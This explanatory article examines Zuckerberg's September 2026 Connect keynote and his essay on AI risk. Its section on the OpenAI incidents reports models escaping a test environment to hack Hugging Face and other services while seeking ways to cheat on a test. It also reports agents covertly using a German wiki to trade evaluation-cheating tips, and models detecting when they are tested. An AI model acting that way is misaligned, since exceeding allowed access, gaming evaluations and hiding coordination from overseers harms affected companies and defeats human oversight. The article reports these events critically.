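# Mark Zuckerberg's case against AI doom at Meta Connect 2026

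## Meta, Connect and the AI debate in September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg is the co-founder and chief executive of Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 23 September 2026 he opened Meta Connect, the company's annual conference, with a speech that contrasted Meta's optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) with forecasts of catastrophe. He then presented an AI assistant and a range of wearable devices. That summer, models from two leading AI laboratories had broken out of their test environments. Two weeks before the speech, a researcher had quit one of those laboratories with a public warning that AI could kill everyone.

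### Meta's business and its conference

Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 as a student at Harvard and still controls the company through shares that carry extra votes. Meta gives its main services away and sells advertisers access to the people who use them. In 2024 advertising supplied about $161 billion of its roughly $165 billion in revenue. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and glasses, lost nearly $18 billion in the same year. Advertising therefore funds both Meta's AI research and the devices on show at Connect, which are a bet on a future business. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead make money mainly by selling access to AI itself.

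Connect is where Meta shows new products to the press and encourages outside developers to write software for them. It began in 2014 as Oculus Connect, a conference for developers of games and applications for headsets made by Oculus, a virtual reality company that Facebook bought that year. For several years the conference was almost entirely about virtual reality, which replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. At the 2021 conference, Zuckerberg renamed the company Meta after the "metaverse", the shared virtual spaces where he expected people to work and meet.

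The emphasis then shifted from headsets to glasses. In 2023 Meta presented a new headset alongside Ray-Ban glasses with a camera and its AI assistant built in. In 2024 Zuckerberg showed Orion, prototype glasses that lay digital images over the real world. In 2025 the main product was a pair of glasses with a small display in one lens, and Meta announced no new headset. Glasses suit an AI assistant better than a headset does because people can wear them through the day, and the camera and microphone pick up much of what the wearer sees and hears.

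### What the terms mean

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or writing and running a program, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users or developers intend, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) defines misalignment as a system's failure to follow human intentions. Agents make alignment a practical matter because a misaligned agent with internet access can do something nobody asked for, rather than just produce a bad answer as a misaligned chatbot would.

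Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual work. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. On 9 September, Deutscher (2026) called this process hypothetical in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* and noted that no laboratory had announced a working version. But Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI to automate parts of model development, and Anthropic had revealed in April that Claude had completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input. People in this debate disagree about how far such partial automation is from a self-sustaining loop.

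A developer releases a model with open weights when it publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so that others can download, run and modify it. Meta did this with its Llama models from 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies that others already have.

"AI doom" is a looser term than any of these. It is shorthand, often dismissive, for predictions that AI will cause a catastrophe, and Zuckerberg and the press use it for outcomes as different as human extinction and mass job loss. People who have these fears tend to dislike the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), puts "doomerism" in quotation marks, as something critics accuse his company of.

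At least four separate fears sit under the label:

- Loss of control: an AI system pursues ends that its developers did not intend, and people cannot stop it. This is a failure of alignment, and forecasts of human extinction mostly rest on it.
- Misuse: the system does what its user wants, and the user wants a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- Mass unemployment: the system works well and behaves itself, and employers find it cheaper than people.
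- Concentrated power: the system works, but a few companies or governments own it and everyone else depends on them.

Amodei lists loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption as separate risks, and he also worries about AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Zuckerberg stresses the distribution of power. In a social media post on 15 September, he called "the right balance of power" the key to a good future (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

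An argument that answers one fear about AI may not answer another, so it matters which fear a speaker means. Open weights spread power more widely, but they also give the model to anyone who would misuse it. A helpful assistant on everyone's phone may ease the worry about who benefits from AI, but it is much weaker evidence that people could keep control of a far more capable system.

### The OpenAI incidents

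Loss of control had largely been a subject for theory and laboratory experiments until July 2026, when it became news. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, with their usual safeguards reduced, could exploit vulnerable software in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

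Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. It had also gone to the police before it learned of OpenAI's part, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. It called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). By the end of the month OpenAI had disclosed that four other public services were also affected, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

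The breach did limited immediate damage. Booth noted that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse, and many observers called the breach a "warning shot".

Experts disagreed about what the warning was. In *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the Associated Press (2026) quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to talk of an AI "going rogue". He argued that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed its prompt, so the phrase deflected some of the blame from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, saw the highest level of autonomy yet in a language model's cyber operations. He was especially surprised that the agent had apparently chosen Hugging Face as a target without human direction. These positions are less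 opposed than they sound. OpenAI's staff were at fault for lowering the safeguards and trusting the isolation, but the incident still bears on loss of control because, as far as Shea-Blymyer could tell, no person then told the models to attack another company.

The breach also became part of the debate over open models, since it could support either tighter control of AI or wider access to it. Hugging Face, which promotes open models, had used a Chinese model to defend itself, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Associated Press that the attack had strengthened his belief in wide access to such tools.

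OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026). Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

The next disclosure was involuntary. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits there from May and June, which went undetected until late August. The agents had used the site as a message board for tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations.

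OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had applied pressure, and did not say when it had learned about the incident. It called the incident misalignment, argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events, and promised its own reporting framework.

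Nolan found no American law that would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident publicly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. After the Hugging Face breach, Democratic members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

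The wiki incident did little damage, since the site was dormant, but it may still matter for judging risk because it raised the possibility that the public record of such incidents was incomplete. More evidence of this came on 24 September, the day after Zuckerberg's speech. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) covered research that identified undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers also suggested that the agents may still have been active in September, with a cryptocurrency exchange as a possible target.

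### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from large amounts of text. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and he said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the laboratories' safety work inadequate to the pressure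 around it, not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He added that private companies should not be making this decision alone, an objection that concerns who holds power as much as whether AI can be controlled.

His testimony drew on three years in the field, only four months of them at Anthropic. In an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried about where the race would lead, since a company under pressure has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that models now detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests harder to trust. "The word doom is kind of silly," he told Mills, given that serious industry leaders are on record about the potential for human extinction.

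Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had given up money by leaving Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested. That loss makes a financial motive less likely, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

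Anthropic gave the Associated Press no immediate comment, but two of its current employees replied to Coxon in agreement. The more senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". His estimate is a personal judgement, and his post gives no calculation to support it. It also covers ten years, while Coxon's warning covers roughly four. Because the head of the relevant research had publicly conceded the central point, Meta's rivals could hardly dismiss the fear as one held only by outsiders.

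Politicians responded within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan, who had recently introduced a bill on advanced models, told Congress to "get off the sidelines". The pace of research added to the urgency. Deutscher noted that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion.

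By the end of that week, Amodei had proposed a plan to curb AI development (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). The heads of rival companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon supported him. Zuckerberg did not, according to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026).

### Timeline, July to September 2026

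- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an unusually automated cyberattack on its systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI confirms that two of its models carried out the attack.
- By 30 July: OpenAI discloses that the incident touched four more public services.
- August: Zuckerberg publishes an essay on AI.
- 4 September: Reuters reports that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in May and June.
- 7 September: The European Commission confirms that it has received OpenAI's report on the wiki.
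- 8 September: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- By 11 September: Meta launches Muse, its consumer AI agent.
- By 12 September: Dario Amodei proposes a three-step plan to slow AI development.
- 15 September: Zuckerberg declines to back a coordinated slowdown.
- 23 September: Zuckerberg opens Meta Connect.

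## What Zuckerberg said in the keynote

Zuckerberg spoke on the evening of Wednesday 23 September at Meta's campus in Menlo Park, California. In *Save the Date*, Meta had promised news about virtual reality, wearables, the metaverse and AI, in that order, but Zuckerberg covered AI first. The virtual reality blogger Skarredghost (2026), in *My point of view about the Meta Connect 2026 keynote*, wrote that the first topic after a short teaser for new glasses was Muse, Meta's AI agent. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *The M-pire Strikes Back*, noted that Zuckerberg also finished with Muse.

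### The opening remarks

Zuckerberg began with the disagreement over AI. He said it was no secret that people in the industry hold "a wide range of views about how the future is going to go", according to the Associated Press report *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). At Meta, he said, "we are optimists because we believe in people".

Zuckerberg said Meta believes that the best way to a good future for everyone is to "put power in people's hands", and that empowering people is "the source of prosperity in the world". He described the "highest purpose of superintelligence" as "creation and invention — not automation". On safety, he said the answer was to "distribute this technology widely and create the right checks and balances", not to leave it "in the hands of just a few".

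The wording of this passage is fairly reliable, since Aristegui Noticias' *Zuckerberg defiende 'empoderar a las personas' con la IA* (2026) has the same statements in Spanish, clause for clause. According to Siegler, Zuckerberg used the theme of empowerment in the opening address to link Meta's past and present, presenting the company as having always been about empowering people, first through social networks and now through Muse. In Argentina, Sánchez Fajardo took the main message to be that AI should extend what individuals can do (*Mark Zuckerberg lanza un mensaje sobre el futuro de la IA*, 2026).

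According to *Zuckerberg defiende «empoderar a las personas» con la IA* (Pérez, 2026), Zuckerberg also admitted that the idea of empowering people with AI had become "surprisingly controversial", and he called building "an act of love" through which Meta expresses its way of seeing the world. Both quotations are translated back from Spanish, so his English may have differed a little.

"Surprisingly controversial" is an odd description of the dispute, because hardly anyone in it objects to empowering people. Zuckerberg's critics doubt that it is safe to build and spread very capable systems this quickly, but they can still want everyone to benefit from AI.

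The most widely repeated phrase, "wild time to be building", is also the hardest to interpret. Huamani and Ortutay quote only those five words, in a sentence of their own about the current moment in the industry, and do not say when in the keynote Zuckerberg used them. They write that he "acknowledged" it, which suggests that he was conceding some turbulence. "Building" is the industry's usual word for making products. He could have meant that the times were exciting, alarming or both, and the quotation is too short to count as an admission of danger.

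### What kind of claims he made

Zuckerberg's opening mixed a description of the industry with values and with claims about cause and effect. Different evidence bears on each.

People in the industry did disagree. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, gave an estimate of the risk of extinction that was far less optimistic than Meta's view. But the disagreement does not support optimism. When well-informed people differ over whether a catastrophe is likely, a listener who cannot settle the matter has some reason to take the possibility seriously.

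Zuckerberg said, "We are optimists because we believe in people." Meta's conduct could contradict that optimism, for instance if its internal planning assumed that AI would go badly. Faith in people is relevant to misuse, which depends on what people choose to do, and to unemployment, because people may find new work. It has much less to do with loss of control, where a system does something nobody chose, as OpenAI's models apparently did at Hugging Face.

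An optimist could fairly answer that people also build the safeguards and repair them when they fail, so believing in people includes believing in engineers. But the claim then becomes a forecast that the engineers will succeed in time, and Hubinger, one of those engineers, was not confident that they would.

Zuckerberg claimed that empowering people is *the* source of prosperity, not one source among several. Yet the internet, on which Meta's whole business depends, grew out of a US Defense Department project, which is hard to describe as individual empowerment. The weaker claim that societies do better when many people have good tools is much easier to defend. Even that claim would be weakened if AI tools spread to almost everyone while most of the gains went to the companies that owned the models. The weaker claim also doesn't settle how fast AI should be developed, since it is compatible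 with giving people powerful tools a few years later.

Zuckerberg's remark about invention and automation was a value judgment. A "highest purpose" is what something ought to be for, so no amount of automated work could prove him wrong. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he had made a similar point as a forecast, writing that invention "will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence". That forecast, which he did not repeat on stage, would be wrong if the main economic effect of advanced AI were to replace existing labour, with few new discoveries or products.

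Meta's plans can still show how much weight it gives the value. On its July earnings call, Meta (2026) told investors of a "large enterprise opportunity" that included selling agents to businesses. On 28 September, five days after the keynote, Meta (2026) launched Meta Enterprise Platform to help businesses use AI to grow, and announced that Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join to run it. Businesses may well use such agents to invent things, but they will also use them for work they now pay people to do, and a company that sells agents earns money either way. This makes "not automation" a poor guide to what Meta sells, although it doesn't contradict a statement about the *highest* purpose, which leaves room for lower ones.

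Zuckerberg's claim about safety matters most to the wider dispute. He predicts that wide distribution of AI, with the right checks and balances, will lead to a safe future, and that concentration will not. The argument for this is familiar from politics. If many people and organisations have capable AI, no single company or government can use it to dominate the rest, and defenders have the same tools as attackers. Hugging Face's use of an open model to defend itself is a small example.

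Evidence that wide access helps attackers more than defenders would count against the claim. This might be true in biology, where making a pathogen could be easier than protecting a population from it. An alignment failure shared by many copies of a system would also count against it, because if a million people had the same misaligned agent, having so many agents would not balance anything.

The phrase "the right checks and balances" makes the claim hard to test. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Zuckerberg named no rule, regulator or threshold. If wide distribution went badly, he could reply that the checks had not been the right ones. To make the claim testable, he would have to say in advance who does the checking and what they have the power to stop.

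"Distribute" is also ambiguous. It could mean releasing open weights, which gives other people control of a model, or offering accounts with a company's agent, which lets people use it while the company can still alter or withdraw the service. Meta runs Muse, the product he went on to present, so Muse could reach billions of people and still leave Meta with a great deal of power over superintelligence.

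He also offered only two options, spreading the technology widely or concentrating it in a few hands. But a developer could favour wide access and still want everyone to slow down, so the danger of concentration is not by itself a reason to reject the proposal for a coordinated slowdown, which he had declined to back the week before.

### Whether he said "doom"

Zuckerberg probably did not say "doom" in these remarks. The Associated Press wrote in its headline that he was pushing back "against AI doom", but neither Huamani and Ortutay nor Pérez quote him using the word. Siegler was using his own words when he wrote that Zuckerberg was "sticking it to the Doomers". Reporters quoted only a small part of a long keynote, so he may have used the word in passing.

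The connection made in the headlines had a basis in Zuckerberg's August essay, where he found it surprising that the discourse from many AI developers was "so filled with doom". His stage line about optimists had a precedent in a July Meta advertisement, which used the words "Call us optimists" and "we're betting on people", according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). At Connect he kept the contrast with the rest of the industry but described the other side neutrally, as people with different views.

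In *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, the journalist Stern (2026) wrote that she and Zuckerberg had talked about "whether AI is going to kill us all" when they met in Menlo Park the week before the keynote. She posted the video just as the keynote ended.

### The risks he named and the ones he left out

Concentrated power was the only large danger Zuckerberg named in the quoted remarks. His phrase "checks and balances" implies that wide distribution also has dangers, since otherwise there would be nothing to check, but he did not specify them. His phrase "not automation" touches on the fear of mass unemployment without mentioning jobs.

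Neither Huamani and Ortutay nor Pérez reported any discussion of loss of control, human extinction, cyberattacks or biological weapons, or any mention of the OpenAI incidents or Coxon's resignation.

Zuckerberg did not talk about extinction in the keynote. A product launch is not an obvious place to do so, and his silence does not show that he had ignored the subject. In August he had written that superintelligence would probably bring greater challenges than any in our lifetimes, and that "We should take this very seriously". But he did choose to raise safety in the keynote, and he discussed only the danger that Meta's own strategy of putting AI in as many hands as possible addresses.

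He was slightly more concrete about privacy, a word Skarredghost was startled to hear him use at all. Zuckerberg announced that some of the processing for Meta's smart glasses would use an encrypted connection to the company's servers, so that even Meta's employees could not read the exchange. Pérez found that Zuckerberg said very little about the strongest criticism of the glasses, that wearers can film people without their consent. He mentioned the light that shows when the camera is recording and the measures against tampering with it.

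Meta also presented glasses with no camera. Stern asked Zuckerberg in an interview whether privacy concerns had led to them. Heer (2026), who watched both the keynote and the interview, notes in *‘Mark’* that Zuckerberg avoided her question and answered only whether Meta had developed the glasses in the past two months in response to recent criticism.

### From the opening to Muse

Muse connected the opening remarks to the products. Zuckerberg called it "the centerpiece of our vision for what we're building," according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. He expected it to "grow into the personal superintelligence" that billions of people would use to reach their goals and improve their lives.

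This was the clearest forecast of the evening, although he gave no date more specific than "in the coming years". It would be wrong if only a minority of people used Muse, or if billions used it but it never became more than a capable assistant. He said that "millions" had already tried it. A day earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that more than 500,000 people used it in its first week. Both figures can be right, since Muse had been out for about two weeks and many people try an app only once.

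Pérez counted at least two important uses of the word "superintelligence" in the keynote. In the opening it meant a technology powerful enough to need checks and balances, but in the part about Muse it became "personal superintelligence", Meta's phrase for an assistant that serves one individual. The word was already in the news because President Donald Trump had announced the day before that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in its official documents.

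Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further than Zuckerberg. According to Huamani and Ortutay, he said Meta was bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone with Muse, as though it had already arrived. Zuckerberg had presented it as something Muse would grow into, and Meta had called an earlier AI model, Muse Spark, only "the first step" in its invitation to the conference. Wang also said that having an AI agent had until now been a "sign of someone who is completely AI-pilled", meaning thoroughly won over by AI, and that Muse would make agents accessible to everybody else.

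Wang and other senior leaders then demonstrated the agent with a mascot that looked like a plush toy. Muse can plan a trip, book a table and order groceries, and users can talk to it aloud and change how it looks and sounds. Having an agent run these errands is useful, but it is a form of automation. Zuckerberg could say that people with fewer errands have more time to create. Still, the demonstrations Huamani and Ortutay describe fit automation, which he had ranked lower, better than the purpose he had ranked highest.

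The presenters then introduced the devices as further places to use Muse. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the company had designed the operating system of its new virtual reality glasses around AI. The film director James Cameron and the Oculus founder Palmer Luckey reacted to those glasses in a video, and Kylie Jenner and the singer Lisa appeared as fashion partners. Skarredghost was surprised at how quickly the presenters got through the new Ray-Ban models. The investor and writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, likewise thought Zuckerberg cared most about Muse, and counted three times that he borrowed from Steve Jobs to sell the hardware.

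This was a large change for a conference that began as a virtual reality event. Zuckerberg explained it by admitting that he had originally expected virtual reality and the metaverse to reach a mass market before AI did. He said AI "will be much bigger and more important", and so Meta had "shifted our focus to building the best devices for personal superintelligence". Siegler pointed out that Zuckerberg had conceded his mistake about the order before, but thought it was new for him to say openly that Meta had changed its focus as a result.

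The mistake was expensive. Reality Labs has lost more than $85 billion since 2021. Meta's priority in 2026 is AI, and it plans to spend up to $145 billion that year on infrastructure and other capital projects.

Zuckerberg expected AI to reach the public later than it did and, to his credit, admitted this to an audience of virtual reality developers. One wrong forecast about consumer electronics is little evidence of whether superintelligence will be safe. But the direction of his error is relevant, because people who want to slow AI's development worry that it will keep arriving before anyone is ready.

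## The July campaign and the August essay behind the speech

Zuckerberg opened the keynote with a short version of a case he had been making since July. His fullest version is *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay from 10 August. The essay gives the reasons he left out on stage and covers dangers he did not mention there, including the loss of human control over AI.

### The July campaign

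Meta began the campaign with a video advertisement on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Zuckerberg posted it on Facebook with the slogan "the future is for everyone". Over scenes of concerts, snowboarding and laughing children, a narrator complained that "some people will have you believe AI will make us less connected" and presented AI as the latest in a series of bets on people that began with Facebook 22 years earlier. A person familiar with the effort told Axios that the video was part of a broader campaign of paid advertising and press coverage.

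For *'Call us whatever the hell you want'*, Osmonbekov (2026) spoke to marketing experts about the July campaign. Mara Einstein, a media studies professor at Queens College in New York, said that Meta had shown people having a great time without addressing how AI would affect them on its platforms. Ana Babic Rosario, who teaches marketing at the University of Denver, thought Meta wanted people to judge its AI by Facebook's original promise rather than the company's recent reputation. Meta had reason to want this, since it was facing lawsuits over its layoffs and its glasses. In his August essay, Zuckerberg did try to explain at length how AI would affect people.

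In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published on 28 July, Zuckerberg asked who would have access to superintelligence. He proposed the same three principles as in the August essay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The next day, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reported that, in a New York Times interview, he had also called for voices "bringing realism to this debate".

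Zuckerberg told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that he had finished the long essay before the newspaper article, although the essay was published last. He said he was publishing it then because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to know his values before those models arrived. He also saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch to AI researchers who might otherwise work for his rivals.

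### The charge against the pessimists

Near the start of the essay, Zuckerberg writes that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". His puzzlement is reasonable. Jacob Coxon struggled with that same conflict and resigned from Anthropic a month later.

The usual answer, which Coxon described, is that people who fear the technology keep building it because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. Zuckerberg uses this reasoning himself later in the essay, so he knows at least one reason why someone might rush towards a future they consider dangerous. He writes that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that does not give it a substantial share of computing power "will inherently fall behind", and he wants Meta to remain competitive.

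The charge also concerns whether the forecasters act consistently with their forecast, which could be accurate even if they don't.

The charge was already somewhat out of date on jobs. Osmonbekov noted that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had recently softened their predictions. Altman was "delighted" that fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he had expected, and Amodei said that automating part of a job might expand the work people do. Some of the worry also came from inside Meta. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was one of more than 1,100 AI company employees who had signed a July statement asking the US government for a framework to slow development. Casey Newton reported this in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, where he also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

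### Individual empowerment

Zuckerberg's first principle is that individual empowerment is the source of prosperity. His argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has made most of its progress when people had the power to pursue their own aims. Major new ideas rarely come from established institutions alone.
2. People disagree about what makes a good life, and neither experts nor a machine can give them one correct answer.
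3. People should therefore decide for themselves what AI does for them.
4. They can do so only if each of them has a capable AI to direct.
5. So everyone should have superintelligence, in free or affordable versions.

His historical examples are the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly, the bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity, and the "kid in a garage" who wanted computers for everyone. The apprentice is Michael Faraday, who made his major electrical discoveries while employed by the Royal Institution in London, which gave him a laboratory. His career is compatible with the premise only because the premise includes the word "alone". But on that reading, the history shows that talented outsiders and institutions do well together, which is a weaker reason to favour individuals over institutions.

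The essay is more persuasive when it argues that people should choose for themselves because they disagree about the good life. Most people would rather set their own goals than have an AI company set them. Personal choice works well for decisions that mainly affect the person making them, such as what to study or which business to start. But the decision whether to build a system that might escape human control affects everyone, and nobody can make it through a personal agent. People normally make such decisions together, through laws and elections. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg objects to the essay's individualism in the title of *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026).

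Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, writes that he is "not a doomer". In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) asked how a "balance of power" fits with the tens of millions of dollars Meta is spending against candidates who favour AI regulation. Newton put the planned spending for 2026 at $65 million, through four political action committees. Companies may lobby, and a bad regulation would be worth opposing, but Zuckerberg's essay about empowering ordinary people gives little space to voting, one of the main ways they exercise power.

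The promise of access for everyone is also far from being met. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly supports Zuckerberg's vision, but in *Manifesto Destiny* (2026) he pointed out that fewer than 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, and that most people who use free ones don't run agents through long tasks. Austin added that 22 percent of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. These figures don't make the goal a bad one, but they do mean that for some time it will reach far fewer people than "everyone."

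Zuckerberg's remedy is a free version, but he does not explain how it would be funded. Austin expects advertising to fund it, and warns that the public should not trust an assistant if advertisers can pay for it to steer its user. Such steering would conflict directly with Zuckerberg's promise to help "each person achieve their goals, not ours".

Frazier also doubted that Meta would follow through. Facebook let users vote on some of its policies in 2009 and later dropped the scheme. It then set up an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, but Frazier thinks the board has largely fallen short of expectations.

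### Invention over automation

The second principle is that the main purpose of superintelligence is invention. Zuckerberg had drawn a similar contrast a year earlier, when he accused other AI companies of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output", as Futurism reported. In the essay he supports it with an economic argument:

1. People have an infinite demand for new experiences and always find new problems to tackle.
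2. Computing power is finite, so using AI for one purpose means giving up another.
3. Inventing valuable new things is worth more than automating existing jobs.
4. People who can direct AI will therefore use it more for invention.
5. Personal AI will also teach people new skills, and no rule requires automation to advance faster than those skills.
6. So if personal AI leads the field, there will be more employment over time, not less.

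Zuckerberg argues that the outcome depends on which companies win. He writes that if the laboratories that focus on automating office work lead instead, people will have "a much harder transition". He therefore accepts that AI could do serious harm to workers.

The weak step in the argument is inferring what people will actually do from what is most valuable. Meta plans to auction extra computing power so that it goes to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but an auction measures value by what bidders are willing to pay. A company that could save a $60,000 salary by automating a job can bid almost that much with some confidence. An amateur inventor with an uncertain idea and no savings can't bid that much and might lose, even if the invention would eventually be worth more to society.

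Frazier made a similar point about investors. Venture capitalists are investing heavily in agents for one profession after another, pursuing work for which employers now pay $1.4 trillion a year in wages. He supports Zuckerberg's aim but concluded that the market "does not seem to agree" with his forecast.

Invention and automation are also hard to separate, and Newton observed that for businesses they go hand in hand. The power loom was an invention that automated weaving. If an entrepreneur's agent invents a cheaper way to handle insurance claims, claims handlers may lose their jobs.

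Zuckerberg replies, with good historical support, that new work has always appeared. He mentions app developers and electric vehicle technicians, and expects one-person studios designing toys and "personal biologists" working on individual treatments. But past machines could do only some human tasks and left the rest to people. Superintelligence could do much of the new work too. His point about finite computing power is the better answer, because it gives employers a reason to hire people even when AI could do the job. That reason weakens as computing gets cheaper. He also refers to "recent statistics" that suggest people's abilities may keep pace with automation, but doesn't name any.

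Meta laid off about 8,000 people in 2026 while it moved resources into AI. In July, employees sued, alleging that Meta had used AI in deciding on the layoffs and that the layoffs disproportionately affected workers on medical, parental or family leave, according to Osmonbekov. Some staff in the company's Applied AI unit compared conditions there to a "gulag" and called their tasks "soul crushing".

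None of this shows that AI took over the 8,000 jobs. A company can cut staff to pay for computers without using them to replace those workers, and the lawsuit concerns how Meta chose whom to dismiss. Zuckerberg also predicts in the essay that companies may shrink while the number of companies grows, so layoffs at one large employer are compatible with his forecast. They fit less well with the smooth adjustment he hopes for, in which people gain the ability to do many new things "before their current jobs change", because the people Meta dismissed lost their jobs first. Some employees in an AI unit also evidently did not see their work there as invention.

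### Balance of power

The third principle is that safety rests on a balance of power. It carries most of the weight in Zuckerberg's reply to predictions of catastrophe:

1. People's values and interests conflict.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favour some values over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. When many people and institutions hold power, they check one another, as they do in democracies and markets.
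4. If one party alone had superintelligence, it would dominate the rest. If everyone had it, nobody would.
5. Billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them. So once billions are using and scrutinising such agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.
6. If most computing power serves people's own goals, people will keep the balance of power even against AI that improves itself.
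7. So the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely.

Zuckerberg is right that no system can satisfy everyone when people want incompatible things. But a system can leave everyone alive without satisfying them all, and nearly everyone shares an interest in that. His point is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers can achieve this much more basic kind of safety. They would need to achieve it whether they built a billion personal agents or one central system.

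To explain the danger of concentration, Zuckerberg imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, because legal skill would no longer depend on resources.

The example leaves out the auction. Zuckerberg writes elsewhere in the essay that police and armies will be able to stay ahead of criminals because their greater computing power will let them get more intelligence "from the same models". By that reasoning, a corporation with a large budget would still have a better lawyer than a former employee using the free version. The employee might be much better off than today, when many people have no lawyer. But the argument for safety depends on power, and equal access to a model would not make power equal.

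### Misuse

Zuckerberg accepts that people will use AI for harm as well as good. In general, he argues that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers. In cybersecurity, he thinks distributing AI widely will give defenders this advantage, because more people will find and fix weaknesses and superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure". He cites Hugging Face's use of an open model after the July attack as a recent example.

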